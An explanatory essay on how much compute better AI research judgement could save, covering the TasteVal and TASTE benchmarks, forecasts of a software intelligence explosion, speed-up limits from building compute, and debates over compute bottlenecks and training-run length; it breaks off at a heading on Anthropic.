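No researcher has perfect foresight, so the practical question is how much compute a realistic improvement in judgement would save. Company accounts and training logs don't show this, because they record which experiments people ran but not which of them a better researcher would have skipped. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the saving directly by giving AI models and human experts the same research problems and computing power, then comparing how much compute each needed to reach a given result.

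### How TasteVal works

Research taste is skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. TasteVal tests only the last two, because each task comes with its problem already chosen.

A model with good judgement may still write bad code, so Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two roles. The Researcher, the model or person under test, decides which experiment to run and describes it in words. The Coder, always Anthropic's Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the numbers without giving advice. It doesn't know whether the Researcher is a person or a model. To check this split, Jaffe and Sherburn also had Opus 4.8 do both jobs, and it did about as well as when it was the Researcher and worked through the Coder.

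Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that models cannot learn the solutions. The tasks include choosing pre-training data, pre-training a language model, fine-tuning, and making a model resist adversarial prompts. To illustrate them, Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar task that is not in the benchmark. In it, the Researcher must choose 500 million tokens from raw web pages in nine languages. A model with 33.5 million weights is trained on those tokens, and the score depends on how well it predicts good text in all nine languages.

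Each attempt can use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours and must finish within 120 hours. The Researcher sees a score after each experiment, but its final result comes from hidden test data. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, with six attempts per model on each task. They also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid each to study the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each task, and the best expert attempt was the standard for comparison.

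The compute multiplier is the compute the expert needed to reach a certain score divided by the compute the model needed. If the expert reached their final score after 40 GPU-hours and the model matched it after 20, the model's multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. If the model ends below the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. For example, if the model took 40 GPU-hours to reach its final score and the expert passed that score after 10, the multiplier is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn average the multipliers over attempts and then over tasks. Early models often scored below even the expert's first submission, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare those models with GPT-4 and convert the result.

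A researcher with perfect foresight would have a multiplier far higher than 2. In the published example, one training run takes about 10¹⁷ operations, or roughly six minutes on an H100 at 30% utilisation. Someone who knew the best selection of text could train just once, using about 1/400 of the 40 hours, plus any compute the selection method needed. Better judgement could save a lot of compute in such a task because almost all of it is information compute.

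### What the models achieved

The table gives results for some of the models. The reasoning models ran at their highest reasoning settings, except GPT-5.2, which ran at "high". A final score of 0 matches a deliberately weak solution, and 1 matches the best expert.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 |
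| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69 to 2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose interval lies entirely above 1. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier can vary by orders of magnitude between them. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in the figure for any one model. The standard is also demanding, since it uses the best of about three expert attempts on each task, while a model's figure averages six attempts.

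Until December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled about every 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0. Final scores, however, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

The two measures can differ this much because scores rise quickly at first and then level off. Once the expert's curve is nearly flat, a model that is only slightly better at every point will pass the expert's final score many hours earlier. A lab that stops at the expert's result and moves on to another problem gets the full benefit of the multiplier. If it spends all 40 hours on the same problem, its lead over the weak solution is only 14% larger than the expert's.

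Some of the models' habits would do more harm outside the benchmark. In the best human runs, people first measured how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Skipping repeats saves compute and does little harm on tasks that Jaffe and Sherburn designed to have low noise.

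The models also relied on known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty, and none had a component missing from the published literature. About 1,600 other experiments from the best runs also had no such component. The human submissions were no more inventive. Of these, 72% combined published components, 20% followed an existing recipe, and 8% changed a published component. TasteVal therefore measures judgement about familiar methods. Judging by Kyutai's logs, familiar methods seem to need far fewer experiments than new ones, so better judgement may save less on them at full scale.

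Predicting an experiment's result without running it is the skill closest to foresight. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main test, given each experiment's description and the earlier results in the same run. They measured the errors relative to the usual change in score between experiments. Guessing that the score will stay the same gives an error of 0.61, and random variation in training makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors. On the current trend, models would close 90% of it by October 2030, which is slow for a skill that should directly affect the compute multiplier.

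### Replacing experiments with thinking

TasteVal's 40-hour budget counts only the time when the chip is running experiments. The Researcher can write unlimited tokens, and the compute that produces them doesn't count. A better model may therefore use some of the compute it saves on experiments for thinking instead.

More thinking seems to help. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn then required the model to write 200,000 tokens before it could idle during an experiment. It began to predict results, list conditions for stopping an experiment early, and read more of the literature. On six tasks, this version needed 1.38 times less experimental compute than Opus 5.0 at maximum effort, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no gain. Its total cost was 53% higher.

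Whether that is a good trade depends on how expensive the experiments are. At the prices Jaffe and Sherburn use, the extra tokens cost roughly $140 per attempt, while a multiplier of 1.38 saves about 11 of the 40 GPU-hours, or about $28. The same amount of thinking would pay for itself if it saved the same fraction of compute on experiments that ran on five chips instead of one. At a frontier company, one experiment a hundredth of the size of GPT-4.5's final run would have cost about $4 million by Epoch AI's central estimate, so even a small chance of avoiding it would justify a great deal of thinking. TasteVal can't show whether thinking is as useful at that scale.

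Companies are already spending much more on AI labour. In mid-August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by use of coding agents, used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI reported in November that the median had reached $2,400 by October. Emberson's analysis of the company's figures, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, is consistent with this.

At $2 per GPU-hour, $2,400 would rent 50 chips for a day. The usage probably takes less chip time than that, since list prices include a profit margin. Much of it is also for writing code, which doesn't replace experiments and may lead to more of them. For every thousand researchers at that level, the bill would be about $0.9 billion a year, or less than 2% of the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026. Five more monthly doublings would raise the bill to $28 billion, so this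 growth rate cannot last long without cutting into the compute for experiments and training.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats experimental compute and inference compute (the compute that runs AI models) as separate inputs to research, and a shortage of either can slow progress. In that framework, a better compute multiplier lets a lab get more out of its experimental compute, but the lab still has to pay for the inference.

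### Problems without a clear score

Research at AI companies is messier than TasteVal, partly because every TasteVal task has a fast and reliable score that the Researcher can see after each experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn removed the score from four tasks, so the models had to work out their own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score visible, so their multipliers might also have fallen without it.

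TasteVal also measures serial compute, meaning one chip runs one experiment at a time. A multiplier of 2 means getting the same result in half the time on the same chip, not in the same time with half the chips. With more time, a researcher can learn from each result before choosing the next experiment, whereas more chips only allow more experiments at once. Frontier companies run many experiments in parallel. Jaffe and Sherburn think the multiplier for parallel compute is probably growing faster than the serial one, but they did not measure it.

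The largest gap is in choosing which problem to work on. Anthropic's *TASTE* benchmark (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to testing this. A model wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced safety researchers scored them individually, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Models have to say which proposal the researchers preferred.

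The best model, Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and most models were close to that, including Opus 5, which did slightly better than the best expert on TasteVal. Skill at running experiments on a given problem evidently doesn't guarantee good judgement about which proposals are worthwhile.

However, TASTE is weak evidence about how much compute good judgement saves. The margin of error is about ten percentage points for each model. The benchmark also scores models on agreement with researchers' opinions, and nobody ran the proposed experiments to see who was right. Before their discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Models did better (69% for Fable 5) when the two proposals answered different questions, which may be closer to how a company chooses between projects.

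In Forethought's note, Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was a sixfold speed-up if every researcher at a company matched its top employee. The survey covers a wider range of skills than TasteVal, including choosing problems. Its baseline is also a median researcher, whereas TasteVal's is the best expert on each task, so a sixfold gain is compatible with TasteVal's multiplier of 2.3. But the survey is a small set of guesses about the overall pace of research, and a proper comparison with TasteVal would require knowing how much of the companies' compute went to experiments.

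### What TasteVal does to forecasts

Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the AI Futures Model, a forecast of AI progress by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others. The model allows for a "taste-only singularity", in which better research taste alone makes each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. How likely this is depends on how quickly taste improves as AI becomes more capable in general.

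Kokotajlo's settings imply that taste doubles with about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability. TasteVal's compute multiplier has recently doubled every 4.6 points. Using 4.6 instead of 8 raises the probability of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

These are big changes to base on a benchmark of eight small tasks. They assume that the trend since December 2025 continues, that the same rate applies to large experiments at frontier companies, and that choosing problems improves as fast as running experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn call the results naive extrapolations. The 95% interval for their doubling rate runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, which includes the figure of about 8 that their estimate replaced. The evidence is also less independent than it may appear, because Kokotajlo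 and Lifland helped design TasteVal and were also behind the survey of eight researchers.

They also used the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which estimates that AI's capability gains do not yet raise research effort fast enough for progress to sustain itself. The estimate is about 0.09 per point on the capabilities index, below the threshold of 0.154. TasteVal adds about 0.15 per point to the productivity of experimental compute. If AI does all the research, that is enough for self-sustaining progress over most of the plausible range of the model's other main parameter. If a third of research spending still goes to people, it is enough only in the upper half of that range, and in none of it once experiments take more than about 30% of the spending.

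### Do only near-frontier experiments count?

TasteVal's experiments fit on one chip, but the experiments that matter most to a frontier company may not. Some sceptics of a software intelligence explosion argue that only experiments close in size to a company's largest training runs count. Davidson gives the example of an experiment that uses 1% of a lab's compute. Better algorithms let a lab run more experiments on models of a given ability, but it still can't run more than 100 experiments that each use 1% of its compute.

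Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller and smaller experiments. He adds that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. He argues that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress would have slowed.

One could reply that the number of experiments each lab can run is what matters. As the earlier example of 500 small experiments showed, a lab can keep that number up if its compute grows as fast as its final runs. Davidson has the impression that the largest runs have also grown faster than the compute of the labs that train them, though he isn't confident.

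OpenAI spent an estimated $4.5 billion on R&D compute outside its final runs in 2024. That would have paid for about 90 experiments that each used 1% of the year's R&D compute, or about 1,150 that were each a hundredth of the size of GPT-4.5's final run. The smaller experiments were not scarce. There is no similar estimate for earlier years, so it isn't clear whether they had become scarcer.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. This elasticity measures how far companies shift from one to the other when relative prices change. An elasticity above 1 means the two are substitutes, while 0 means extra labour is useless without more compute. They got 2.58 when they counted all research compute, and approximately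 0 when they counted only near-frontier experiments. The answer therefore appears to depend on how large experiments need to be.

The near-zero result is much weaker than it looks, because Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from press reports of OpenAI's spending in 2024. Their near-frontier calculation then adjusts for training compute, which cancels out the research compute they had derived from it. The result therefore reflects only how each company's headcount changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu warn that the near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has varied over time.

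Whitfill and Wu's model is more useful for showing what the dispute is about. In it, the number of useful experiments equals research compute divided by the size of the largest training run, multiplied by a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If they can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, the factor is 1,000. Whitfill and Wu hold this factor constant, but better judgement could plausibly raise it, which would allow more useful experiments on the same chips.

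### How large the important experiments were

Peter Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured the compute behind 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the operations in all the experiments of the paper behind it. About half the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or with only eight H100 chips. A quarter took almost no operations, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and needed no training runs to prove they worked.

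The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. That is about a fifteenth of the compute in the largest of the Olmo team's small data experiments. One H100 at 30% utilisation can also do about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in TasteVal's 40 hours, so the benchmark's budget is large enough for an important discovery.

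The compute behind these innovations has been growing about 2.5 times a year, while the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year over a similar period. The experiments have therefore shrunk relative to the final runs by a factor of about 1.6 a year, or more than tenfold in five years. This supports Davidson's view that useful experiments don't have to grow as fast as the largest runs.

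Barnett's figures are incomplete, though, because he counted only the experiments reported in the original papers. He left out failed attempts and most later tests at larger scale, and closed companies publish few of their innovations. His totals are therefore lower bounds on the compute researchers used, although researchers might have managed with less if compute had been scarce.

### Innovations that pay off only at scale

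An experiment large enough to discover an innovation may still be too small to show how valuable it is. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, removed innovations one at a time, and measured how much more compute the models then needed to perform as well. Most innovations saved less than half of the compute, and together they reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

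The Transformer was the major exception. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, the architecture it replaced, to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. At 2017 training scale, the gap was about 77-fold. Extrapolating to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 352-fold gain from replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer.

A change in how developers scaled up their models also became more valuable as models grew. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published the Kaplan scaling law, which favoured making models larger over giving them more data. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the number of weights and the amount of data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch was worth a factor of 3.7 by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the switch and the Transformer together account for 88% of the gains they could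 explain.

This weakens Davidson's argument that progress continued while near-frontier experiments became rarer. If most of the measured progress came from two innovations whose value grew with the size of training runs, progress could have continued for years with few new discoveries, and it would have been much slower if training runs had stayed the same size, as they would in a software intelligence explosion.

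Innovations like these are also hard to recognise early. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some may even make small models worse, so a researcher who tests an idea at one small size could reject something as important as the Transformer. But their own experiments showed the Transformer's advantage growing even in models with fewer than 30 million weights. A researcher with good judgement would test an idea at several small sizes and look at the trend, which takes far less compute than one large run.

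The Kaplan scaling law shows how extrapolation can go wrong. Later work traced the law's errors partly to the small size of the models it was based on. A developer that trusted the extrapolation would have used 3.7 times as much compute as necessary at 2023 scale, and the error did not show at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested.

Henry Josephson, in the Epoch AI newsletter, takes a position between the two sides. He thinks the largest advances need a lot of compute to show their value, but that experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s are probably enough to identify them. Such experiments are far smaller than a frontier run, though very large by the standards of a few years ago. One of his examples is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs and is most useful in large models. Critics object that anyone could have predicted that benefit with simple arithmetic.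 Large experiments are less necessary when theory is good enough to predict their results.

There is less evidence about newer methods. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a fixed twofold gain from this design, but one later study found a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations and another found a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰. In both studies the gain grew with scale. Reinforcement learning also seems to work poorly on small models, though nobody has measured how its value changes with scale. By contrast, a data filter that helps small runs may become useless or harmful in large ones.

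The Forethought note also argues that more compute reduces the need for judgement. An innovation whose value grows with scale becomes easier to spot as experiments get larger. At today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM, so a researcher would hardly need good taste to choose it. Some of the success that developers credit to research taste may therefore be due to their growing supply of chips. On fixed hardware, they would have to rely more on small experiments and on reasoning about how the results scale.

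## How much faster progress could go if only building compute remained

A developer with a fixed stock of chips can finish models sooner if each one needs less compute. Better judgement saves only the compute used to gather information, so the share used to build the final model limits the speedup.

### The speed-up formula

Let b be the building share, so that information compute makes up 1 − b of the total. If better judgement divides information compute by m, the same models need this fraction of the compute they needed before:

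b + (1 − b)/m

The time falls in the same proportion, so the speed-up is the inverse:

speed-up = 1 ÷ [b + (1 − b)/m]

As m grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches but never exceeds 1/b. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program can run when only part of it can use extra processors.

| Building share (b) | Where the figure comes from | Speed-up if m = 2.3 | Speed-up if m = 10 | Limit (1/b) |
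|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6% | OpenAI, 2024 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 10.4 |
| 12.3% | Z.ai | 2.0 | 4.7 | 8.1 |
| 17.8% | Olmo 3 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| 22.6% | MiniMax | 1.8 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| 32% | Olmo 3, with its synthetic data | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.1 |

The first four shares count only final training runs as building compute, and the last also counts the data that Olmo 3 learned from. The 2.3 is Opus 5.5's compute multiplier on TasteVal.

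At m = 2.3 the building share hardly matters, because experiments still take most of the compute. Even a company with no building compute would gain only a factor of 2.3. The building share starts to matter when judgement is much better than that. A company reaches half of its limit when its information compute has shrunk to the size of its building compute, which takes a multiplier of 9.4 at OpenAI's share and 3.4 at MiniMax's.

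Each improvement in judgement also makes the next one less valuable. If OpenAI cut its information compute by a factor of 2.3 and trained the same models, its building share would rise from 9.6% to about 20%. A second cut of the same size would then speed OpenAI up by 1.8 times, compared with 2.0 times for the first.

### A year's models in 35 days

If building uses 9.6% of a company's compute and all its chips can work on one run at a time, building takes 35 days of the year and experiments take the other 330. A multiplier of 2.3 on experiments would cut the 330 days to about 143, so the company would finish the year's models in about 178 days.

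The GPT-4.5 run shows why the 35-day figure is unrealistic. By Epoch AI's central estimate, the run cost about $390 million, equal to 28 days of OpenAI's 2024 spending on R&D compute. It actually took about 122 days on 63,000 chips. Finishing in 28 days would have required more than four times as many chips, spread over several data centres, with no loss of efficiency.

A company with perfect foresight could get around this by training several large models side by side. It would finish as many models in a year as the formula allows, though each would still take 122 days. That works if the models are independent. But if each model has to help make the next, as a teacher or AI researcher, the company can complete only three generations a year, no matter how many chips it has. In that case, the length of a training run matters more than the building share.

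### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that every chip can do every job. But experiments can run on scattered or older chips that would be unsuitable for a large training run. If half of OpenAI's experiment chips were unsuitable for final runs, perfect foresight would speed up its progress by a factor of 5.7 instead of 10.4.

The calculation also ignores the compute that AI researchers use to think. If they take up a fifth of the R&D chips, as in the *Slow corporations* scenario, everything else runs at 80% of the speed. The gain at a multiplier of 2.3 then falls from 2.0 to 1.6, and the limit on the gain falls from 10.4 to 8.3.

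The most doubtful input is b. The company figures leave out synthetic data, teacher models and other necessary work, so the true limits are probably lower than those in the first, second and fourth rows. Rapid growth in compute also makes the calculated limits too high. In the earlier example of a company whose compute triples every year, the accounts show a final-run share of 25%, which suggests a limit of 4. But if its compute stopped growing, each model would still need as much compute for experiments as for training, and the limit would be 2. The lower limit is the relevant one because a software intelligence explosion takes place on fixed hardware.

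### More models or better recipes

The last assumption, that the developer still trains the models it had already planned, is the most likely to be wrong. If a company's experiments suddenly became ten times as informative, it would have little reason to cut its research budget to a tenth, because it could keep the budget and learn ten times as much.

Suppose a company finishes one flagship model a year, and its recipes normally become three times as efficient each year. If better research doubles the pace, the recipes become nine times as efficient. The company still finishes one flagship a year on the same chips, but the model is as good as one trained with three times the compute under the old pace of research. The speed-up formula would give no speed-up, since the number of models is the same.

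Better recipes also reduce the compute needed to build a model of a given ability. If recipes become three times as efficient, OpenAI could rebuild its 2024 models with a third of the compute, and the limit for producing models that good would rise from 10.4 to about 31. So 1/b limits how many runs of a planned size a company can complete, but not how good the models are.

A company can accumulate a year's worth of better ideas for its training recipe in a month, but its customers and its own AI researchers benefit only after it trains a model with them. Anyone arguing about an intelligence explosion therefore has to answer two separate questions: how fast research can go and how long training has to take.

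### Davidson's ceiling on research speed

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula. Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is cognitive labour, all measured relative to today. The weight α determines how much compute matters compared with labour, and Davidson sets it to 0.5. The parameter ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so compute and labour are complements when ρ is negative.

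If compute stays at 1, ρ is negative and labour grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero and the pace of progress approaches α^(1/ρ). When α is 0.5, this limit is 2^(−1/ρ).

| ρ | Elasticity (σ) | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.3 | 0.77 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 10 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
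| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The value of −0.4 comes from American manufacturing. Erdil and Barnett used it to argue that a software explosion would end before efficiency improved tenfold. Davidson isn't sure how they got that figure, but agrees that a ceiling of about six would rule out very fast progress from the start.

Davidson's main reply is to infer ρ from which ceilings seem plausible. Economists' estimates of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which correspond to ceilings between about 2 and 100. Davidson finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers could speed up today's progress by less than ten times, and a tenfold ceiling corresponds to a ρ of about −0.3. He also finds ceilings below 30 rather implausible, so he thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He bases this on his own judgement and conversations with people in the field, and concedes that a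 sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

He also distrusts the economic estimates. They usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of having more workers, not faster-thinking or cleverer ones. Estimates over longer periods also tend to give values of ρ closer to zero. The economist Chad Jones suggested in 2003 that this is because firms need time to find methods that suit a new balance of inputs. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might do that in days or weeks.

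But a company that reorganised its research around abundant labour would still have to find out whether the new methods worked, and by his own account that may take experiments.

Davidson says that the difference between a ρ of −0.2 and a ρ of 0 is small until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. It is small with 10 times the labour, when progress is 2.8 times as fast for a ρ of −0.2 and 3.2 times as fast for a ρ of 0. But with 1,000 times the labour, progress is already 10 and 32 times as fast, respectively.

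### Two ceilings of about ten

OpenAI's building share and a ρ of −0.3 both give a ceiling of about ten, but this is a coincidence. The limit of 10.4, from OpenAI's building share, is how many times faster a company could complete its planned training if it needed no experiments. The CES ceiling of 10 is how many times faster research could go with unlimited labour when experiments are still necessary. Davidson's formula doesn't include building compute, and the speed-up formula doesn't account for how far labour can replace experiments.

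It is possible to combine them. In the CES formula, doubling both inputs doubles the output, so if unlimited labour makes research ten times as fast on the same compute, it can also produce the same research with a tenth of the compute. The CES ceiling is therefore the largest value that m can take. With b at 9.6%, the overall speed-up for the same planned models would be:

- 3.9 times if ρ is −0.4
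- 5.4 times if ρ is −0.3
- 8.0 times if ρ is −0.2

These are all well below the ceilings that either approach gives alone.

The formula's symmetry is also a problem. With α at 0.5, it treats labour and compute identically, so it gives unlimited chips the same ceiling as unlimited labour. If ρ were −0.4, today's researchers could go only 5.7 times as fast with infinite compute. Few people would have guessed that the two ceilings are the same, since researchers with infinite chips could try every setting at full size, whereas infinite researchers without chips could run no experiments.

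The ceiling is very sensitive to α, which Davidson calls less important for his purposes. At a ρ of −0.2, raising α from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the ceiling for unlimited labour from 32 to 6 and raises the ceiling for unlimited compute to about 400. When a company chooses its inputs to minimise cost, α is the share of research spending that goes to compute, so α should be above 0.5 for a company that spends more on experiments than on researchers. If Davidson is right about which ceilings are plausible, this strengthens his argument that ρ must be close to zero, but the ceilings themselves are less certain than they appear in the table.

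### Estimates from the companies' own choices

Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* estimates the elasticity using data from AI companies instead of manufacturing. It finds 2.58 for research compute in general and −0.10 for near-frontier experiments. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the −0.10 estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

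In Davidson's terms, an elasticity of 2.58 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6, which puts no ceiling on how much faster progress can go. An elasticity of zero gives a ceiling of 1, so extra labour achieves nothing. The two estimates cover nearly the whole range of opinion, yet both are based on the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

Their model is more useful for working out what each answer implies. Algorithm quality, A, improves at the rate θA^φF^λ, where θ is a constant, F is research effort and λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. The exponent φ determines whether further proportional improvements get easier (φ above 1) or harder (φ below 1) to find as algorithms improve.

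If the elasticity is below 1, fixed compute limits F, so progress explodes only if φ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find a φ above 1 implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion. If the elasticity is above 1, progress explodes if φ + λ is above 1, which earlier estimates suggest is possible.

They don't say which version is right, but they give a reason to doubt the higher figure. Allowing for the size of the largest training runs changed the estimate, which should not have happened if compute in general were the right input. The lower figure has worse data, because it depends more on their assumed ratio of one to three between research and training compute. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI implies that compute outside final runs was about nine times the compute in them, though assuming the wrong ratio would not affect the result if the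 true ratio were constant.

### Whether training runs could get shorter

The speed-up formula takes building compute as given, and an explosion would require each generation of models to help build the next. In their report on a software intelligence explosion, Daniel Eth and Davidson argue that companies could shorten their training runs as recipes improve. If recipes became 30 times as efficient, a company could put the whole gain into a better model, or it could cut the run to a third of its length and still train with ten times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for the recipe's efficiency). On the same chips, a 90-day run would then take 30 days, and another 30-fold gain used the same way would bring it down to 10 days.

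Eth and Davidson treat the length of a training run as an economic choice. A longer run gives a stronger model, but the company has to commit earlier to a recipe that will be out of date by the time the run ends. Suppose a company with a fixed number of chips wants the strongest possible model by a certain date. If it trains for a time T, the compute is proportional to T, and the recipe's efficiency relative to the best one available at the end of the run is e^(−rT), where r is the rate at which recipes improve. The product of the two is largest when T = 1/r, so the best run length gets shorter as recipes improve faster.

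Faster research makes shorter training runs more attractive. If training recipes become three times as efficient every year, the best run length is about 11 months. If they become twice as efficient every month, it is about 44 days. Actual runs are shorter than 11 months, since companies also want something to sell in the meantime.

In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson estimates how much retraining would slow such an explosion. His central guess is that software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, although the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the company must also halve its retraining time, which it can do by using one more doubling to train an equally good model with half the compute. This requires six doublings instead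 of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

Retraining matters more when progress would otherwise be extremely fast. If one doubling of software would otherwise be enough to double the pace of progress, retraining would mean it takes two. Davidson concludes that retraining makes such aggressive scenarios much less extreme.

His spreadsheet model gives a much larger delay. It starts with a 100-day training run of 10²⁹ FLOP and software whose efficiency would double in about 35 days if the amount of AI labour stayed the same. With half of the compute going to continuous retraining, the explosion takes 16 months instead of 5. The results differ because research speeds up suddenly in the spreadsheet, while training runs are still 100 days long. In the simpler analysis, companies have already shortened their runs as research accelerated.

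Which assumption is better depends on how quickly AI takes over research. METR's findings, covered later in this section, suggest a gradual speed-up, which supports the smaller delay. But the spreadsheet gives retraining half of the compute, well above any estimate of the share AI companies use to build their final models. A company could give retraining a smaller share, which would speed up its research but slow its retraining.

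### Improving a model without retraining it

Companies can also improve a model that already exists. In 2023, Davidson and several colleagues reviewed techniques such as giving the model tools, writing better prompts, having it produce several answers and choosing the best, and fine-tuning it on new data. They expressed each gain as the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. The gains applied to particular benchmarks, so a technique equivalent to a fivefold increase on one kind of task might not have helped on others.

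Progress could speed up more for improvements that need little compute than for new models, because final runs use a much smaller share of their compute. In Olmo 3, final runs took 32% of the GPU-hours for pre-training but only 8% of those for post-training. If only those runs remained, progress could be at most about 3 times faster in pre-training and about 13 times faster in post-training. A company that relied on post-training for most of its progress would therefore gain far more from better judgement, and wouldn't have to wait three months for each improvement to take effect.

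It couldn't do that for ever, though. Post-training works on what the base model has already learned, and nobody knows how far it can go before the base model becomes the constraint. Davidson's estimate that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months leaves out these techniques, and he says large gains from them could allow a much faster explosion.

### Reasons for long runs to continue

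The argument for shorter runs depends on training being easy to divide among chips. Davidson notes that if it isn't, retraining could slow an explosion much more than he estimates. On fixed hardware, a run that needs half the compute takes half the time only if it can still keep all the chips busy. Keeping them busy is easy if the run needs less compute because it uses less data. If it needs less because the model is smaller, each chip has less to do between exchanges with the others and spends more of its time waiting.

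Some stages also have to follow one another. A team can't start fine-tuning until the base model exists, and in the Olmo 3 timetable everything after pre-training took about 12 of the 56 days. Reinforcement learning adds a further delay, because the model has to finish writing its attempts before the trainer can learn from them. More chips allow more attempts at once but don't make a single long attempt faster.

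A company may also prefer to use greater efficiency to train a better model rather than to shorten the run. A rival that used all of a 30-fold gain for capability would have a model with three times the effective compute, although two months later. Companies have already become much more efficient, but by Davidson's account leading models still take around three months to train. Based on the calculation above, this could change if progress became much faster.

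Davidson's simple analysis treats research and retraining as consecutive steps, which exaggerates the delay because a company can keep improving its recipes during a run. But it leaves out the time a developer needs between runs to test the finished model and decide whether it is safe to use. Testing a more capable model can take longer, and AI labour would shorten only the parts that people are willing to hand over.

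### What has happened at Anthropic

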